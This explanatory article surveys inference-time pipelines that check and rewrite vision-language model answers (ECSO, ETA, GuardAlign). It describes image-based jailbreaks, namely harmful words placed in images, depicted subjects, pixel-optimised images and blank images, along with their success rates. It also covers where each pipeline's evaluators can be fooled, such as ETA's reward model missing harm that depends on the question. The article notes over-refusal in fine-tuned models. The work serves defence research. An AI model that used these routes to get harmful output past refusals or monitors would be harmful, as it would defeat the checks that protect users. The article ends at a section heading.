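# Checking and correcting the answers of vision-language models at inference time

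## What does it mean to check and correct a vision-language model's answer as it runs?

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about pictures and text together. For example, a user might upload a bar chart or a page of handwriting and ask about it. OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open-source LLaVA are well-known vision-language models. Developers usually start with a language model that already refuses harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime, and then add vision. The refusals then become less reliable, and a model that refuses a written request may comply if part of it is in an image.

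Developers can respond by retraining the model, or they can leave it unchanged and add checks around it. An evaluate-then-correct pipeline checks the image a user sends and the answer the model drafts, and rewrites the answer if it looks unsafe. It does this at inference time, which is when the trained model is in use. Examples include ECSO and ETA, both from 2024, and GuardAlign, from 2026.

### From image to answer

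In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) divide a vision-language model into three parts. The image encoder turns a picture into visual embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that represent what the picture contains. A connector, often a very small network, converts those vectors into a form that the language backbone can process. The backbone is a text model that takes in the converted vectors and the user's words as one sequence and writes the reply. In LLaVA-1.5, which many experiments in this field use, the encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with texts, and the backbone is a language model called Vicuna. LLaVA's developers kept the encoder fixed and trained the connector and the backbone. MiniGPT-4's developers trained only the connector, so without an image that model, which is also open, behaves exactly like its backbone.

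The reply comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Ding, Li and Zhang (2024), in *ETA*, write the probability of a complete answer of *L* tokens as a product:

$$P(Y_L \mid E_I, E_T) = P(y_1 \mid E_I, E_T)\prod_{i=2}^{L} P(y_i \mid Y_{<i}, E_I, E_T)$$

$E_I$ stands for the image vectors after the connector, $E_T$ for the vectors of the user's text, $y_i$ for the *i*-th token and $Y_{<i}$ for all the tokens before it. Each factor is the probability of one token given the image, the user's text and everything written so far. The opening words therefore strongly influence the rest, and a reply that begins with an apology will probably continue as a refusal. The procedure never revises a token once the model has produced it, and never reviews the finished answer as a whole. An evaluate-then-correct pipeline adds that review from outside the procedure.

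### Safety training and jailbreaks

After its first round of training, a language model predicts likely text, which can be harmful. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) describe the two usual remedies in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with the replies they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model to predict which replies people prefer, then adjust the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly. Both methods make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, but neither reliably removes the underlying knowledge, and Gong and colleagues point out that the model may well retain it from its earlier training.

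A jailbreak is an input that gets round this training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, trace the word to the first iPhone in 2007, whose restrictions users learned to bypass. Gong and colleagues give a stricter definition, in which a rewritten version of a forbidden request is a jailbreak if it is more likely than the plain request to get an answer that serves the original purpose. By this definition, a jailbreak need not work every time. The definition also excludes harmful questions asked openly, even if a weakly trained model answers them, although several of the standard tests include such questions.

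Image-based jailbreaks come in three broad kinds. The simplest puts the harmful words in an image and keeps the typed text neutral, so the backbone never receives those words as text. Gong and colleagues reported that this approach succeeded 82.5% of the time on average across six open-source models.

An image can also depict the subject of the request, while the typed question refers to it only indirectly. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with showing the words themselves as an image, using the same set of questions. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, showing the words raised the attack success rate much more than depicting the subject did. Attacks succeeded 41.0% of the time with text alone, 45.4% with a generated picture of the subject, 71.5% with the words shown as an image, and 72.1% with both in one image.

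The remaining kind of attack uses a picture with no recognisable harmful content. The attacker runs an optimisation program that gradually adjusts an image's pixels until the model becomes more likely to produce harmful text. The result can look like an ordinary photograph with some noise on it. Qi and colleagues found that one such image made the model less likely to refuse many requests that the optimisation had never targeted. On MiniGPT-4, the success rate for requests to attack people over their identity rose from 26.2% with an ordinary picture to 78.5% with the most effective altered one. Their main method needs access to the model's weights, though images made for one model also had some effect on others. A check that searches pictures for harmful subjects may miss an image like this.

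### The four stages of a pipeline

In its general form, an evaluate-then-correct pipeline runs as follows:

1. Screen the image. An evaluator, the part of the pipeline that decides what is unsafe, estimates whether the picture contains harmful material.
2. Draft an answer. The vision-language model replies as it would without any protection.
3. Judge the draft. An evaluator rates the text of the reply. This can be a separate model or the vision-language model itself, prompted to assess its own output.
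4. Correct the answer. If the evaluation comes out unsafe, a correction step generates a safer reply. Otherwise the draft goes to the user untouched.

Actual systems drop or rearrange some of these stages. ECSO, for example, starts by checking the draft answer. *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reduces the process to detection followed by response. In its own design, a text-only model examines the request before the vision-language model answers. Checking early avoids drafting an answer that no one will see, but the evaluator has to guess from the request what the model would have written.

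Suppose a user photographs the inside of a fridge and asks what to cook. The image screen flags nothing, the model drafts an omelette recipe, and the judge rates the recipe as safe. The user receives the same text the unprotected model would have given, but a little later, because the pipeline must hold the draft until the judge has rated it.

Now suppose another user sends a picture of a written request for help with a fraud, and types only a polite request for help with what the picture shows. A filter that reads only the typed text would find nothing harmful. If the pipeline works, the screen flags the image, the model drafts a reply that complies with the request, and the judge flags the draft. Before the user sees the draft, the correction step replaces it with a new reply, which might decline and explain how to recognise and report that sort of fraud.

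The two verdicts can also differ. A history student may upload a violent war photograph and ask which battle it shows. The image is flagged, but the answer is harmless. Someone else may attach a holiday photo to an openly harmful question, so the image passes but the draft answer is flagged. Designers have to decide whether one flag is enough to trigger a correction. If it is, the student is more likely to face over-refusal, meaning the refusal of a harmless request. If both flags are required, the harmful answer can get through because the holiday photo wasn't flagged.

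### Changing the model instead

The main alternative to checking and correcting answers at inference time is fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's weights. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduces VLGuard, a training set built from 2,000 images, 977 harmful and 1,023 safe. Each safe image comes with a harmless instruction and a harmful one, so the image alone does not determine whether the model should refuse. GPT-4 with vision wrote the instructions and example answers. Developers can train a finished model on VLGuard (post-hoc fine-tuning) or add it to the data they first use to teach the model to handle images (mixed fine-tuning). *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a much larger set of 93,258 training examples, each pairing a preferred answer with a rejected one.

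Fine-tuning can look like an almost complete solution on tests of harmful requests. Guo and colleagues reproduce figures for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 in which mixed fine-tuning cut attack success from 90.4% to zero on the FigStep test, and from 87.5% to 0.9% on harmful instructions about safe images. Fine-tuning also adds no extra checks when the model answers, which matters to anyone serving many users.

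But fine-tuning requires access to the weights, suitable data and a training run for every model, and it can change abilities unrelated to safety. In Ding and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, post-hoc fine-tuning with VLGuard lowered the model's perception score on MME, a general test of visual ability, from 1,506 to 1,421 out of 2,000. Scores do not always fall, however, as mixed fine-tuning raised the model's score on MMBench, another general test, from 64.6 to 68.0. Over-refusal seems to be the more consistent problem, since Guo and colleagues found that VLGuard-trained models were strongly inclined to refuse even a plain request to describe a harmless photograph.

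Ding and colleagues describe fine-tuning as resource-intensive. That fits the SPA-VL dataset better than VLGuard, whose 2,000 images add very little to an ordinary training run. Flexibility is a better reason to prefer a pipeline, because a developer can attach it to an existing model, make it stricter by moving a threshold, or remove it, all without retraining. Zhang and colleagues say that defences relying on prompts at inference time generalise badly, and Ding and colleagues say the same of models trained on a limited range of harms. The evidence from Guo and colleagues doesn't fit either complaint well, because the fine-tuned and prompt-based defences they examined worked well against unfamiliar attacks but made mistakes on harmless inputs. A developer can also combine the two approaches, as Ding and colleagues did when they ran their pipeline on Llama 3.2 Vision, a model that had already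 gone through safety training with images.

### The tests and what they count

Most of the evidence on these pipelines comes from six tests. They differ a good deal in where they put the harmful content, and this alone can make a defence do well on one test and poorly on another.

| Test | Size | Where the harm sits | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL Harm | 265 questions, 5 in each of 53 categories | Often the text, with a web image from the same category of harm | Unsafe answers to a wide range of questions about images |
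| MM-SafetyBench | 1,680 questions with three images each, 5,040 pairs | Image | Whether pictures that show or name a subject draw out answers in 13 scenarios |
| FigStep | 500 questions, 50 on each of 10 topics | Image, as written words | Whether the model follows harmful writing in a picture |
| VLSafe | 3,000 items | Text, beside ordinary photographs | Whether the model answers openly harmful questions when an image is present |
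| VLGuard | 1,000 test images, 1,558 items | Image, text or neither, depending on the subset | Refusal of harmful inputs and helpfulness on harmless ones |
| Optimised-image test of Qi and colleagues | 40 instructions | Text, together with an altered image | Whether the altered image breaks down refusals |

Published counts of the questions in FigStep differ. Gong and colleagues, who created it, wrote 50 questions on each of 10 topics, for a total of 500. Ding and colleagues give 520, but their unsafe rates on the test, such as 58.60% and 7.80%, are possible with 500 answers and not with 520. The two figures for VLGuard are both correct because 558 of its 1,000 test images are safe, and each of those appears twice, once with a harmless instruction and once with a harmful one.

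The optimised-image test has only 40 instructions, so with one answer to each, a single changed verdict moves the result by 2.5 percentage points. Ding and colleagues also made the test harder by adding a phrase to the text that pushes the model to start its answer by agreeing, so their results on it reflect an attack through both text and image.

MM-SafetyBench has a different weakness. Five of its 13 scenarios concern political topics or legal, financial and health advice, where Liu and colleagues count an answer as unsafe if it offers a political opinion or leaves out a professional disclaimer. LLaVA-1.5 failed 79% to 95% of those questions even without an image. A high average failure rate on this benchmark therefore combines help with crimes and investment tips given without a disclaimer.

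Two measures recur in the results. The unsafe rate is the share of answers that a judging model labels unsafe. Ding and colleagues used MD-Judge, a language model fine-tuned to classify answers by safety. The attack success rate is the share of attacks counted as successful, and it depends heavily on how the researchers judge success. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 decide, Qi and colleagues read the outputs themselves, and Zong and colleagues searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as successful if they found none.

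Searching for phrases takes little computation but is crude. The list that Ding and colleagues use includes the word "illegal", so an answer that calls an act illegal and then explains how to do it counts as a refusal. A harmless description of the picture that contains no apology counts as a successful attack. For the smaller LLaVA-1.5 on MM-SafetyBench, the unsafe rate was 40.5%, while the phrase-based attack success rate was 84.5%. On the optimised-image test, the unsafe rate was the higher of the two, at 97.5% compared with 85.0%. Guo and colleagues compared phrase matching with Llama-Guard, another judging model, and found that the two agreed about as often as chance would predict. Percentages from phrase matching and from a judging model are therefore not comparable.

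Both measures can also give good scores to a model that fails to understand. Liu and colleagues count irrelevant answers as safe, and they found that some models scored well because they misread the picture. They added a separate refusal rate to expose such cases. Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) still object in *MME-Safety* that existing benchmarks rely on one-dimensional metrics, and they rate a response's reliability separately from its risk. A model can also easily reach an unsafe rate of zero by refusing everything. Of the six tests in the table, only VLGuard has a separate subset of harmless requests, on which such a model would fail.

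## Why does an image weaken a model's refusals?

When an attack succeeds by hiding harmful words in an image, it is unclear whether the model missed the harm or noticed it and answered anyway. Adding an image can also make a model more willing to answer a typed request that is openly harmful. The clearest experiments therefore keep the harmful words in the text and change only the image.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Some hold that the mere presence of an image suppresses refusals. Others point out that the underlying language model learned to refuse from text alone, but receives an image as vectors that match no word. A third group blames the training that teaches a language model to handle images, which could weaken refusals even in conversations without an image.

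### The same question with and without a picture

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced ECSO, tested five open models on 1,110 harmful questions from VLSafe. Each model got every question once with its photograph and once without. The photographs are harmless, and a model doesn't need them to answer the questions. In one example, the photograph shows a skier and the user asks how to hurt other people with skis.

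For four of the five models, the share of harmless answers fell from nearly 100% without the photograph to only about 20% with it. Qwen-VL-Chat's share also started near 100% but fell much less. The wording and each model's weights were the same in both runs, so the photograph must have caused the difference.

Even a blank image, which has nothing to do with the question, weakens refusals in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a blank image raised the attack success rate by 28 percentage points on HADES, a set of 750 harmful prompts with matching pictures. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect on 100 harmful prompts, where the success rate rose from 37% to 76%. The blank image turned 39 harmless answers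 into harmful ones and no harmful answers into harmless ones.

An image can weaken refusals merely by being present, and a relevant image weakens them further. HADES has five generated pictures for each prompt, and Wei and colleagues ranked them by how closely they matched the text. LLaVA-1.5-7B complied more often when the match was closer. Attacks also succeeded more often as the researchers reduced the noise covering a harmful picture.

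But a relevant picture does not always make the answer worse. Gou and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight scenarios from MM-SafetyBench, where the typed question refers to the harmful subject only indirectly. The model gave harmless answers to 81.9% of the plain text questions and 85.0% of the questions with a generated picture. With the harmful words shown as an image, the figure fell to 48.1%. (That is the average of the eight scenarios. The paper prints 31.7%, which does not match its own rows.)

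Some answers to generated pictures were harmless because the model misunderstood the picture. In one case, it mistook a picture about hacking for ordinary computer work and explained how to set up a workspace. This does not contradict the VLSafe result, because the typed questions in VLSafe already contained all the information the model needed.

### Vectors that match no word

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, each with its own vector. Safety training on text uses only these vectors, but a connector can produce image vectors anywhere in the same space. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from each other. Ding and colleagues suspect that this is how images get past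 the backbone's refusals.

To test the idea, they replaced each visual embedding with the nearest word embedding before passing it to the backbone. For a visual embedding $e$ and a vocabulary of vectors $V$, the replacement is

$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_{v \in V} \frac{e \cdot v}{\lVert e \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Everything else about the model stayed the same. The unsafe rate fell for all four models on both tests:

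| Model | SPA-VL Harm, original | SPA-VL Harm, after replacement | VLSafe sample, original | VLSafe sample, after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.04% | 39.25% | 78% | 40% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.75% | 24.91% | 61% | 41% |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 46.79% | 35.09% | 77% | 47% |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 27.55% | 21.51% | 15% | 7% |

Ding and colleagues overstate their case when they call results of this kind direct evidence for their hypothesis, because the replacement also destroys information. LLaVA-1.5 represents a picture with 576 visual embeddings, and rounding each one to a word discards any detail the vocabulary cannot express. Ding and colleagues' conference slides show one image converted into a string of tokens that includes "Gun", "black" and many repetitions of "weapons", mixed with word fragments and characters from other scripts.

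A model that receives this string may no longer recognize what the picture shows. It might then answer a SPA-VL question vaguely, and a judging model would probably label a vague answer safe. The repeated word "weapons" could also prompt a refusal by itself, since the backbone now receives a harmful word as text.

Losing the picture's details should not make VLSafe's questions harder to answer, because the model doesn't need the photographs to answer them. But rounding could still weaken the picture until the model behaves almost as if there were no image, and Gou and colleagues had found that models refuse when there is none. LLaVA-1.5-7B also still gave unsafe answers to 40 of the 100 questions after rounding, even though every vector it received then belonged to a token. In Gou and colleagues' test, it gave hardly any unsafe answers without an image. The two groups used different samples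 and judges, but the gap is large enough to suggest that unfamiliar vectors are not the whole cause.

A useful control would remove a similar amount of information without moving the visual embeddings onto words. For example, researchers could group the embeddings into clusters and replace each embedding with the centre of its cluster. They would choose the number of clusters so that the model lost as much accuracy on ordinary picture questions as it does after word replacement. If the unsafe rate fell just as far, lost information would be enough to explain the original result. If the rate hardly changed, the distance from words would matter. A quicker check would be to repeat the word replacement with a blank image, which has almost no information to lose.

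Yang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by changing how they trained the connector. They first compared a handful of existing models and found a correlation of 0.71 between unsafe rates and the gap separating image vectors from text vectors. With so few models, which also differ in many other ways, that is weak evidence. They then added a penalty during the connector's training:

$$L_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert f_a^{v}-f_b^{t}\rVert_2^2$$

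Here $f_a^v$ is one of the $m$ image vectors and $f_b^t$ is one of the $n$ text vectors in the same training example. The penalty is the average squared distance between them, so the connector learns to place images closer to words while still supporting accurate captions.

On the HADES prompts with real photographs, this training cut the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 68.3% to 52.0%. The model's average score on ten general tests fell only slightly, from 49.6 to 48.5, so it probably did not become safer by getting worse at understanding pictures. But 52.0% is about twice the 26.1% that Yang and colleagues measured for the text-only Vicuna-7B. On FigStep, LLaVA's unsafe rate barely changed, from 59.0% to 58.8%, although that of another model, ShareGPT4V, fell from 46.9% to 35.1%. The distance between image and text vectors therefore seems to be one of several causes of weaker refusals.

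### Does training on images erode refusals?

Developers usually train the backbone further when they add vision. Zong and colleagues argue that this makes it forget some of its safety training. To measure the loss, they gave the same text prompts to several vision-language models and to the language models beneath them, without any images. AdvBench contains plainly harmful instructions, while XSTest mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. These are the attack success rates, based on searching for refusal phrases:

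| Change | AdvBench | Harmful XSTest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B to LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.3% to 6.5% | 9.5% to 26.5% |
| Vicuna-13B to LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.4% to 2.1% | 5.5% to 10.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat to MiniGPT-v2 | 0.0% to 19.0% | 3.0% to 16.5% |

The models also answered more of the harmless XSTest questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91.2% of them, compared with 74.0% for Vicuna-7B. So the training seems to have made the models more willing to answer, whether or not the request was harmful.

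Some of the harm came from the training data. Llama-Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's data as unsafe, and Zong and colleagues retrained the models without them. LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate fell to 5.8% on AdvBench and 22.5% on XSTest, still well above Vicuna-7B's. Llama-Guard may have missed some unsafe examples, but Zong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning weakens refusals even when the data is clean. One possible explanation is that a model refuses less after training on examples that rarely call for a refusal.

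Ding and colleagues also found some loss of safety without images, on the SPA-VL questions. Guo and colleagues instead attribute the weakness to image inputs and reject further training and forgetting as the cause. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the behavioural evidence mostly supports them on the size of the two effects. Training on images raised the success rate of plain harmful instructions by about three points, while adding a photograph to VLSafe questions cut the share of harmless answers by nearly 80 points. MiniGPT-v2's rise of 19 points on AdvBench is harder to reconcile with their view.

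MiniGPT-4 uses Vicuna as its backbone with no further training, so the backbone cannot have forgotten anything. Yang and colleagues measured unsafe rates between 48.0% and 59.5% for MiniGPT-4 on three sets of HADES images, compared with 26.1% for text-only Vicuna-7B. The comparison is rough because the Vicuna versions may differ, but it suggests that an image can weaken refusals even when the backbone has forgotten nothing.

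Training could also weaken refusals in a way that text-only tests would miss. If nearly all of a model's image examples end in a helpful answer, it may learn to answer whenever an image is present and still refuse as before when there is none. This would fit Gou and colleagues' results and help explain why fine-tuning on VLGuard's 2,000 images has such a large effect. None of these experiments tests the idea directly.

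### Does the model still recognise a harmful request?

Guo and colleagues based their case on the models' internal features, the vectors a network computes as it processes an input. They recorded last-layer features for the harmful and harmless instructions in VLGuard under three conditions: the text given to the original language model, the same text given to the version trained on images, and the text and its image given to that version. They averaged each input's features over all its tokens and plotted the averages with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional data on a flat plot while trying to keep similar items close together.

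In the original language models, harmful and harmless instructions formed clearly separate groups. After training on images, the groups stayed mostly separate for text-only inputs but overlapped when an image was present. Guo and colleagues repeated this on three pairs of models and concluded that vision-language models cannot tell safe inputs from unsafe ones when the input includes an image.

The averaging is a serious weakness because it covers only the words in the text-only conditions but includes the visual tokens when there is an image. If an instruction takes up 40 tokens and the image 576, the words make up about 6% of the average. The two instructions that VLGuard pairs with each safe image would therefore have almost identical averages, even if the model had fully encoded the difference in the text. Averaging over the words alone in all three conditions would have been a fairer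 comparison.

A t-SNE plot is also a poor way to show that information is absent. Two groups can overlap on a two-dimensional plot and still be easy to separate in the original space, which has thousands of dimensions. A better test would be to train a simple classifier on the features and measure its accuracy on new examples.

Wei and colleagues ran a test closer to this on LLaVA-1.5-7B and two other models, and reached the opposite conclusion. They paired openly harmful text with images and used only the last token's features, which avoids the averaging problem. In the middle and later layers, simple classifiers could distinguish harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered, with nearly perfect scores. They propose that the model internally represents the request as harmful but fails to refuse because the image shifts its internal state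 in a direction associated with compliance.

They also criticise the earlier work for using prompts that moved the harmful words from the text into the image. Changing the wording might itself alter the answer, and a picture can't easily convey an abstract harm such as fraud. This objection applies more to MM-SafetyBench than to Guo and colleagues' analysis, since many of VLGuard's harmful instructions are harmful even without the image. The way Guo and colleagues averaged the features is the bigger problem.

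Separate groups of features for harmful and harmless questions don't prove that the model recognizes harm either, because the questions also differ in topic and vocabulary, and a classifier might be picking up on those differences. The models' answers are more direct evidence. Wei and colleagues found that a substantial share of harmful answers contained a warning about risk, law or ethics, so in those cases the model had at least detected that the subject was sensitive.

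Zhang and colleagues describe a phishing request that a model answered both with and without an image. Without an image, the model gave a legal and ethical warning before the harmful answer. With a blank image, it skipped the warning and gave a detailed guide. They interpret this as a loss of safety framing, not of knowledge. But without the warning, readers can't tell from the text whether the model recognised the harm.

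Guo and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. With harmless instructions, LLaVA gave more attention to harmful images than to safe ones. For a given image, the attention was almost the same with harmful and harmless instructions. The researchers suggest this raises the risk of unsafe output from harmful images. It might help explain why another model, Qwen2-VL, wrote hateful or racially biased captions for offensive images when the researchers asked only for a description.

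However, VLGuard's harmful images include memes and advertisements, which often contain writing, and writing may attract attention for reasons unrelated to harm. Attention to harmful content also can't explain why a blank image weakens refusals. Such attention may make some pictures more dangerous, but it is a poor explanation for why images in general weaken refusals.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and the effect varies widely among later ones. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same blank-image test on several later models, attack success on Pixtral-12B rose from 48% to 81%, nearly as large an increase as on LLaVA-1.5-7B. It rose from 4% to 7% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and fell from 5% to 2% on InternVL3-8B, but neither change was statistically significant. Some other recent models refused more often with a blank image.

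The presence of an image can't by itself explain these differences, because every vision-language model receives image vectors and only some become less safe. Safety training that includes images may have taught the newer models to refuse with or without an image, but the blank-image test can't confirm this because the models also differ in their image encoders and training data. For the same reason, the results don't show whether training on images from the start protects a model better than adding vision to a finished language model. Testing that would require two otherwise similar models that differ in when images entered their training.

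Even a model that is unaffected by a blank image may respond differently when the image contains the request. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) extends MM-SafetyBench by moving the whole instruction into the image without changing its meaning. Averaged over the 13 scenarios, this raised attack success by 3.7 percentage points on a Qwen model, 7.9 on an InternVL model and 9.3 on a LLaVA model. These increases are much smaller than the largest blank-image effects, but attack success rose in every comparison, including those with attacks that already showed part of the request in an image.

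### What each explanation implies for a defence

The explanations are largely compatible. Further training can make a backbone somewhat more likely to answer any request, and unfamiliar image vectors can then weaken the refusals that remain. In the fine-tuning dispute, Zong and colleagues counted how often models complied with text requests, while Guo and colleagues looked at whether features stayed separate. A model can keep its features separate and still comply more often.

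If the image itself suppresses refusals, a defence can remove it and let the backbone answer from text. ECSO replaces the image with a written description, since deleting it would leave many ordinary questions unanswerable. This approach depends on the backbone refusing reliably without an image, so it is less effective the more training on images has weakened those refusals. If they have weakened, a developer would need either to check the answers to text-only requests as well or to fine-tune the model to restore its refusals.

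If the main problem is the distance between image vectors and words, developers could train connectors that keep the two closer together, as Yang and colleagues did. At inference time, they could use a separate evaluator rather than rely on the backbone to notice harm in a picture. Ding and colleagues reached this conclusion and built ETA to check both the image and the answer with an outside evaluator.

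The dispute over recognition matters most for deciding which model should do the judging. If Wei and colleagues are right, the model already has the information it needs, and asking it to review its own draft may be enough. In support of this view, Gou and colleagues found that models could usually identify their own unsafe answers, with or without the image. If Guo and colleagues are right, a model given an image judges requests poorly, and a text-only model should assess them instead. But both findings can be true, because harm may be easier to recognise in a finished answer than in a question the model has yet to answer.

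## How does a pipeline decide that an answer is unsafe?

An evaluator classifies an image, a request or a drafted answer as safe or unsafe. If it misses a harmful answer, the user receives it, and if it wrongly flags a good one, the correction step may spoil it. ECSO, ETA and GuardAlign differ in what their evaluators check and how much evidence they require before flagging something. LLM-Pipeline, the text-only design from Guo and colleagues, checks the request before there is an answer.

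| Evaluator | What it reads | When it flags |
|---|---|---|
| ECSO's self-judgement | Image, request and drafted answer | The vision-language model says "yes" when asked if the draft is harmful |
| ETA's image score | Image | CLIP score of 0.16 or above against a list of unsafe categories |
| ETA's answer score | Drafted answer | Reward-model score of 0.06 or below |
| GuardAlign's patch detection | Image, cut into patches | Transport score of 0.42 or below for a patch |
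| LLM-Pipeline | Typed request, sometimes with a caption | A text-only language model refuses the request |

### Asking the model about its own answer

ECSO needs no second model. Once the vision-language model has drafted an answer, it receives a new prompt containing the image, the request and the draft, and must say yes or no to whether the draft is harmful, unsafe and unethical. Gou and colleagues write this as

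$$s = F_\theta\bigl(v, P_{\text{det}}(x, \tilde{y})\bigr)$$

where $F_\theta$ is the model, $v$ the image, $x$ the request, $\tilde{y}$ the draft and $P_{\text{det}}$ the wording of the prompt. The verdict $s$ is a single word, so ECSO has no threshold for a developer to adjust.

To test whether a model can recognize harm in an answer it has just written, Gou and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them safe and half unsafe according to GPT-4 and a manual check. Five models then classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers also tried replacing the answer with the request, shown with either its image or a caption of the image.

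| Judging model | From the answer | From image and request | From caption and request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 96.6% | 90.2% | 91.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.0% | 75.6% | 82.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 92.7% | 84.8% | 88.9% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 88.5% | 84.3% | 83.0% |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 86.9% | 61.3% | 66.0% |

A judge that labelled every answer "safe" would score 50%. Two of the five models scored at least 95%, and all five scored highest when they judged the answer. LLaVA had generated all 1,000 answers, so it was the only model judging its own output.

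Gou and colleagues suggest that harm is more explicit in an answer than in a request or an image. They also cite the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Another possible reason is that a model has to choose its opening words before it has written the rest of the answer, whereas a judge sees the whole answer and is asked directly whether it is harmful. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

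The choice of answers probably made the task easier, too. All the unsafe answers came from two sets of harmful requests, 236 from MM-SafetyBench and 264 from VLSafe, and all the safe ones came from the ordinary instructions used to train LLaVA. A judge could therefore do well just by flagging any answer about crime or violence. A harder test would include safe answers on those subjects, such as refusals of harmful requests or a paragraph about a battle.

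False alarms on everyday questions were rare. The five models flagged between 0% and 4.6% of their answers across three general tests of visual ability. Gou and colleagues assumed that all the answers were harmless. But questions in such tests seldom come near a sensitive subject.

An experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests that ECSO's self-judgement can work quite well, although they say it struggles to assess safety accurately and blame it partly for ECSO's weaknesses. On the optimised-image test, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 97.5% of the 40 instructions without protection and 95.0% with ECSO. When they kept ECSO's self-judgement but used ETA's correction step, the rate fell to 25.0%, close to the 22.5% for ETA as a whole.

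With one answer per instruction, those figures correspond to 39 unsafe answers without protection and 10 with the hybrid. If the drafts were the same in both runs, self-judgement must have flagged at least 29 of the 39, so most of ECSO's failures on this test came after it had flagged the draft. However, the hybrid scored slightly lower than ETA on MMBench (64.08 compared with 64.69), which suggests that self-judgement raised more false alarms than ETA's evaluators.

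### Scoring the image

ETA's evaluators come from outside the vision-language model. Before the model drafts anything, CLIP compares the image with one fixed sentence, which states that the image contains unsafe, pornographic, violent, political, physically harmful, illegal or private content. The score is

$$S_{\text{pre}}(x_I) = \max\bigl(\cos(C_I(x_I),\, C_T(P)),\, 0\bigr)$$

where $x_I$ is the image, $P$ is the sentence, and $C_I$ and $C_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. The more closely the image matches the sentence, the higher the score. Taking the maximum with zero removes negative values, which makes no difference to the verdict because ETA flags an image only at 0.16 or above. A photograph of a street fight might score 0.21 and trigger a flag, while a bowl of soup at 0.09 would pass.

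Ding and colleagues supported this approach by scoring 100 unsafe images from MM-SafetyBench and 100 safe ones from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The scores clearly separated the two groups. However, the groups also differ in style, because MM-SafetyBench consists of generated pictures and images of written words. Some of the separation could therefore come from style rather than harm. A fairer comparison would use ordinary photographs for both groups, or generated pictures for both.

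The image score also doesn't depend on the user's question. A war photograph gets the same score whether the question is about history or about how to hurt someone. "Political" is one of the listed categories, so an election poster could trigger a flag. Because the sentence combines seven categories into a single vector, an image that strongly matches one of them may match the whole sentence only moderately.

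The image score seems to have flagged the altered image in the optimised-image test, even though that image is mostly noise. ETA corrects an answer only if it has flagged the image, so the large drop in unsafe answers implies that the image scored at least 0.16. But Ding and colleagues describe using the same image with all 40 instructions, so the result counts as only one success for the image score.

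### Scoring the answer without its question

ETA's second evaluator is ArmoRM, a text-only reward model of the kind used to score replies in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model normally takes both the user's question and the answer as input, which causes problems when the harmful content is in the image.

In the earlier fraud example, the reward model has no access to the picture that contains the request. With only the polite typed text, the request seems innocent, so a refusal looks unhelpful and detailed instructions look like a good answer. The harmful answer could therefore get the higher score.

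Ding and colleagues solve this by discarding the user's question. In its place, the reward model gets a fixed prompt asking for a response without any safety issues. The prompt says that instructions for harmful activities should score low and that a refusal with helpful advice should score high. In symbols,

$$S_{\text{post}}(Y) = \pi_r(Y)$$

where $Y$ is the drafted answer and $\pi_r$ is the reward model with this prompt in place. ETA flags the answer at 0.06 or below. On MM-SafetyBench, the new prompt separated the scores of harmful and harmless answers more clearly than the usual format did. The number 0.06 has no meaning outside this combination of model and prompt, so a developer who changed either would have to choose a new threshold.

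Without the question, however, the reward model can't detect harm that depends on it. If a user asks whether some ethnic group is less intelligent than others and the vision-language model replies "Yes", the reward model receives only that word, which is harmless by itself.

The fixed prompt makes this case worse, because it also includes a rule that an answer of a single word, number or phrase should score high. The rule presumably protects ordinary visual questions, many of which call for very short answers. It may also make some of ETA's results look better. TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures, mostly expects a word or a short phrase, so a low rate of false alarms there is weak evidence of how the reward model scores a full paragraph on a sensitive subject.

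### One flag or two?

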